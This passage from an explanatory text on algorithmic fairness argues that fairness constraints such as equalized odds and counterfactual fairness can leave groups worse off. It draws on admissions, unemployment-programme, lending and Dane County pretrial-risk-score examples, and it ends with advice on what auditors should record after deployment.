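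The best rule that meets this requirement admits the target group's stronger half, which includes 60% of its would-be graduates and 40% of its other applicants. To match those rates in the majority, the college has to admit 50 applicants from the majority's stronger half and 30 from its weaker half, while turning away 30 from the stronger half.

| Rule | Majority students | Target-group students | Graduates |
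| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Best rule with equalized odds | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Stronger half of each group | 80 | 80 | 120 |
| Ten places moved from the majority to the target group | 70 | 90 | 115 |

The last rule produces more graduates than the first and admits more of the target group, so anyone who values both goals would prefer it, however they weigh them. Economists call the first rule Pareto dominated.

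Equalized odds doesn't help the target group's would-be graduates. Of these applicants, 60% get a place under the first two rules and 65% under the third. Compared with admitting the stronger half of each group, equalized odds changes only which majority applicants get in. It cuts the admission rate for the majority's would-be graduates from 90% to 60% and raises the rate for its other applicants from 10% to 40%.

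### Two cutoffs and three conditions

A graph can show each possible rule as a point, with the number of target-group students on the horizontal axis and the number of graduates on the vertical. The best rules lie along a frontier, where the college can increase one number only by reducing the other.

Under every rule on the frontier, the college admits applicants within each group from the strongest down to some cutoff. If it instead rejected a stronger applicant and admitted a weaker one from the same group, swapping the two would raise the expected number of graduates without changing either group's share of the places.

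The college chooses one cutoff for each of the two groups. It must fill its places and admit would-be graduates from both groups at equal rates. These two requirements determine both cutoffs, so the college can't also adjust them to equalise the rates for other applicants. In the example, the cutoffs that admit 69% of would-be graduates from each group admit 8% of the majority's other applicants and 54% of the target group's. In another population, the rates for other applicants could match by coincidence, but a small change in that population would separate them again.

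The swapping argument also applies to corrections that change flags at random. The COMPAS correction added flags to low-risk White defendants without regard to their scores. Giving the same number of flags to the defendants with the highest scores would have caught more of those who would reoffend, if the scores rank risk at all well.

### What the theorem assumes and covers

Nilforoshan and colleagues assume that everyone with a say agrees on which applicants are worth admitting and on how applicants rank within each group, though they can disagree about how much priority the target group should get. Applicants' value to the college must also vary continuously, without large clusters of people who are exactly equal. The example above has such clusters, so it illustrates the argument but isn't strictly an instance of the theorem. Under these assumptions, the result holds for almost every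 population in the mathematical sense, meaning that exceptions are possible but negligibly rare. The theorem concerns exact equality, so a cutoff rule that only keeps the gaps small can still be on the frontier.

The theorem covers counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness and counterfactual fairness, including versions that let group membership affect the decision in some ways but not others. A similar result holds for ordinary equalized odds. Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding. Here it requires only that the same share of each group's rejected applicants would have graduated. A rule on the frontier can sometimes meet it, but not in one common case that Nilforoshan and colleagues analyse, where the target group is less likely to graduate. They don't study benefit fairness, which is satisfied by treating people in order of expected benefit, a cutoff rule.

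They also simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that could admit half of them. A third of the applicants were from the target group, which had fewer educational opportunities on average, and this lowered both their preparation and their test scores. For every criterion, some available rule did better on both goals than the best rule that satisfied the criterion.

The loss was especially large under counterfactual fairness, which required the college to admit by lottery. The simulation's formulas imply that about 31,000 of the 50,000 students admitted this way would graduate. If the college instead admitted the top half of each group by test score, it would admit the same number from the target group, and roughly 39,000 students would graduate.

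### Why counterfactual fairness can require a lottery

Suppose the college knows only each applicant's group and test score, and an applicant with any given score could have had any score in the other group. Suppose also that the highest chance any applicant has of admission is 80%. Counterfactual fairness requires an applicant with that chance to have the same chance, on average, across all the scores she might have had in the other group. Since nobody's chance is above 80%, the average can be 80% only if everyone in the other group has an 80% chance. The same argument, starting from an applicant in the other group, shows that everyone in her own group must have an 80% chance too. Every applicant must therefore have the same chance, which is at most 50% if there are places for only half of them.

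Adding a fact that group membership doesn't affect, such as age, lets the college distinguish between applicants only by that fact. It could admit older applicants first, but it still couldn't use test scores.

The exception is when changing groups would shift every applicant's score by the same amount, because the college can then use cutoffs that differ by that amount. In the earlier exam example, this happens when ρ, the correlation between a pupil's marks as a girl and as a boy, equals 1. If ρ is 0.5, the only fair rule based on sex and marks is a lottery. Nobody can learn ρ from data, so a school could never establish whether it can use marks at all under the criterion.

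### Replies

The dominance argument has little force against someone who thinks that equally promising applicants are entitled to equal chances, even if this means fewer degrees or places, because the theorem doesn't cover such preferences. The admissions example is still awkward for this view, because nobody in the target group gains from the equality.

Later papers have mostly changed how they measure fairness instead of disputing the proof. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) accepts the result and proposes to measure unfairness by the effect of decisions on people's lives. Many rules on the frontier can be perfectly fair by this measure. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) also measures fairness by the average effect on each group, and identifies the best rules for any degree of fairness, from none to full equality. The goal can also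 be to help the worst-off group instead of closing the gap. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) separately criticises counterfactual fairness, giving an example in which every rule that satisfies it seems intuitively unfair.

Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraint and include the preference for diversity in the goal. They admit this is hard, because somebody must estimate the effects of each decision and find out what people want. The college would also need a different cutoff for each group, which the law may not allow.

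### Forecasting outcomes before deployment

Using a score changes who gets treated, so its error rates on recorded outcomes may change too. Error rates on the outcomes people would have had without treatment are more stable, but they don't measure whether anybody is better off.

A model that keeps predicting well after deployment isn't necessarily helping people. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on predictions that change what they predict. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on the data that follow its deployment produces the same model. It is "performatively optimal" if no other model would have a lower loss when each is judged on the data that follow its own deployment. In general, neither property implies the other. The loss usually measures prediction error, so a school's model could meet either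 standard even if every pupil it flagged went on to fail.

Zezulka and Genin give a formula for forecasting outcomes directly. Write "pre" and "post" for before and after deployment. Then

P_post(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σ P_pre(Y = 1 | a, x, d) × P_pre(x | a) × P_post(d | a, x),

where the sum runs over every combination of recorded facts x and treatment d. The first two terms come from old records. The last is the new policy, which the agency has to specify.

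For example, suppose half the women at a job centre have a 60% risk of long-term unemployment without training and 45% with it. The other half have a 30% risk without training and 25% with it. If 20% of each half now get training, the overall rate is 0.5 × 57% + 0.5 × 29% = 43%. If the centre gives all the places to the first half, 40% of them get training and the forecast overall rate is 0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 30% = 42%.

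Like the error-rate estimates, the formula needs consistency and exchangeability. It also needs three other conditions. Each programme must remain as effective as before for the same kind of person. The mix of people using the service must stay the same. The new policy must not give anyone a treatment that nobody like them received before, because there would be no record of how it works for them. The first condition fails if, for example, a course only moves its participants ahead of other job-seekers in the queue for the same vacancies, in which case expanding it would help nobody.

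### Which job-seekers to help first

The Swiss study of unemployment services used this approach when it found that fairness constraints left women worse off than an unconstrained score did. A conventional audit would have recommended a constraint because the unconstrained score flagged women more often. Among people who became long-term unemployed, it flagged women at a rate 17 percentage points higher than men, and its false positive rate was 6 points higher for women. Those higher scores gave women more places in effective programmes.

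Zezulka and Genin also compared two policies for using the same score. Flanders contacts the people at highest risk first. A proposal in Austria would concentrate support on people with middling prospects, on the grounds that programmes do little for those with very good or very bad ones. The researchers modelled the Austrian proposal by giving priority to people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk.

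| Policy, with the unconstrained score | Long-term unemployment overall | Gap between women and men |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Highest risk first | 38.6% | 3.2 points |
| Middle risk first | 38.6% | 3.4 points |
| Highest risk first, five times the places | 34.6% | 0.9 points |
| Middle risk first, five times the places | 34.6% | 1.2 points |

Passing over the people at highest risk saved nothing and left a slightly wider gap. The results were similar for non-citizens, whose long-term unemployment rate was 51.5%, compared with 35.7% for citizens.

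The choice of programme mattered more than the choice of whom to help first. Giving people the available programme with the best estimated effect, instead of a random one, cut overall long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points, or 3.7 points when there were five times as many places. Caseworkers can't choose programmes this way if they know only a person's risk.

The forecasts treat the estimated effect of each programme on each person as exact, although these estimates are uncertain. They also do not account for what the job-seekers want. The data are from 2003, so the gains at a service today may be larger or smaller.

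### Loans that lower credit scores

Fairness constraints can also harm people by giving them too much of something. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied how a bank's choice of whom to lend to affects borrowers' credit scores. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a person's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

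A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan profits, on average, only from lending to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. As long as the ratio of loss to gain is higher for the bank than for the borrower, the most profitable lending policy never lowers a group's average score.

A small invented example shows how a requirement to lend to equal shares of two groups can reverse this.

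| Chance of repaying | Smaller group | Larger group |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 90% | 20 people | 320 people |
| 70% | 20 people | None |
| 50% | 60 people | 80 people |

Without the correction, the bank lends to everyone in the top row, which is 20% of the smaller group and 80% of the larger. To equalise lending rates, it could refuse good borrowers in the larger group or accept bad ones in the smaller. Accepting bad borrowers costs the bank less because the smaller group has few people, so it lends to 80% of each group.

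| Policy | Loans to the smaller group | Average change in the group's credit scores | Bank's profit (one repaid loan = 1) |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Highest profit | 20 | +10.5 | 170 |
| Equal lending rates | 80 | −3 | 100 |
| Best for the smaller group's scores | 40 | +12 | 160 |

Equal lending rates leave the smaller group with lower scores than if the bank had lent it nothing. The last policy, the alternative Liu and colleagues recommend, improves the disadvantaged group's outcomes as much as possible within a limit on the bank's losses. Here it costs the bank about 6% of its profit.

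The researchers ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, lending to each group at the same rate lowered Black people's average score. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that equal rates did not lower the average. Equal opportunity, which here means lending to the same share of the people in each group who would repay, did not lower it in either case, although the researchers prove that it can in other populations.

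The result depends on how accurately the bank predicts repayment. If it underestimates one group's ability to repay, it lends that group too little, and a fairness constraint is more likely to help. The model also assumes that being refused a loan does no harm, and the researchers chose the changes of 75 and 150 points themselves. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) replaces such assumed effects with records of what happened to people after an earlier model's decisions.

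### A randomised trial in Dane County

A trial of the score itself can make many of these assumptions unnecessary. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision making, describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first randomised field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judges' decisions.

The county was testing the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also adds a warning if the risk of violent crime is high. The PSA uses criminal history and age, but not race or sex. A further set of rules turns the ratings into a bail recommendation.

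In the experiment described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), clerks calculated the PSA in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. Case numbers were sequential and only one clerk knew them in advance, so the assignment was as good as random. The judge could require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court that requires no payment.

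Their preliminary analysis covers 1,891 people from the first year of the trial, each followed for 12 months. The percentages below come from their published counts.

| | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail, everyone | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Cash bail, women | 20.9% | 16.2% |
| Cash bail, men | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| Cash bail, White people | 23.4% | 25.0% |
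| Cash bail, non-White people | 27.3% | 26.3% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Overall, the PSA made almost no difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. The gap between men's and women's cash bail rates grew from 5 to 12 percentage points. But the trial included only 400 women, so the change in their rate has a margin of error of about 8 points.

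Imai and colleagues then looked at whether the PSA changed decisions for the right people. They separated arrested people into the dangerous, preventable and safe types described earlier. If the PSA made judges stricter with people whose crimes strictness would prevent, the half of the trial with the PSA should have fewer crimes. Random assignment is enough to show the direction of this effect, as long as strictness never causes crime and the PSA affects people only through the bail decision. Estimating its size also requires exchangeability, which is doubtful here because judges sometimes heard about a person's job, family and time in the area, none of which is in the data.

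With that caution, they found suggestive evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men at high risk. Judged by principal fairness, the PSA widened an existing difference between the sexes and had little effect on racial differences. They also found that its recommendations may be too severe unless a county gives great weight to preventing new crimes and missed court dates.

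Existing racial differences remain when the effect on them is small. According to the Government Performance Lab's *Advancing Pretrial Justice*, Black residents made up 5% of the county's population but 44% of referrals to its pretrial services between 2018 and 2020. The trial began after arrest, so it couldn't detect unfairness in who was arrested.

### Later work on the trial

The overall effect may have been small partly because judges were free to ignore the score. PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing where the judge called the decision close and went along with the PSA. But in many cases a printed recommendation may not change what a judge already intends to do. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the same trial, found that decisions didn't always match the recommendations, whether or not the judge had seen them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions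 with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the data to simulate judges who respond to scores in different ways, and examined how this alters the estimated effect. A trial therefore measures the effect of a score when particular judges use it, and another court may get a different result.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) used the trial to look for better scoring and recommendation rules that would be as transparent as the existing ones. Readers can check the preliminary estimates against the final report to the county, Griffin, Danser and colleagues' *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024).

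The county stopped randomising before it had complete results. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that judges would get the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The researchers had planned to follow each case for two years, so the last outcomes were still two years away. The change also meant there would be no new comparable cases without the PSA, which are needed to check its later effects.

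A second trial of the PSA has since taken place in Utah. *Triage Score* (2026) uses that trial to compare three ways of deciding: the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. It also notes that a judge's release order doesn't always free the defendant, who may stay in jail because of other charges.

### What to record after deployment

An auditor should therefore record both the treatment ordered for each person and the treatment they received, which for a pretrial score means the days they spent in jail. The auditor should also record the score, whether staff saw it, what they decided and what happened afterwards. With this information for each group, an auditor can ask who was treated, who was missed and who benefited.

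Ordinary records answer the first two questions. An untreated person's recorded outcome is their untreated outcome, so the people a service missed are simply those who went untreated and had the bad outcome. The school district from the earlier sections shows how informative this can be. These are its figures before it had a score and after it followed one with equal recorded error rates:

| | Minority, before | Minority, after | Majority, before | Majority, after |
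| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Had a tutor | 126 | 74 | 168 | 137 |
| Had no tutor and failed | 48 | 64 | 84 | 59 |
| Passed because of a tutor | 58 | 36 | 45 | 58 |

The district could fill in the first two rows from a list of tutored pupils and the gradebook. Those rows already show that more minority pupils are going without help and failing. A change in the pupils or the exam could produce the same pattern, so the district should compare years with similar pupils and exams. Some of the pupils who failed without a tutor would have failed even with one.

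The last row is the number of pupils treated multiplied by their average benefit, and no list contains it. A tutoring lottery like the one suggested earlier would help estimate it, and Zezulka and Genin suggest building some randomisation into the policy from the start. The district could, for instance, tutor the pupils with the highest scores and draw lots for the remaining places among those just below them. The results for each group would show how much tutoring helps pupils near the cutoff, though not those at the top of the list. If a group is small, the district should run the lottery for several years, since one year's results may be too uncertain to reveal even a large difference.
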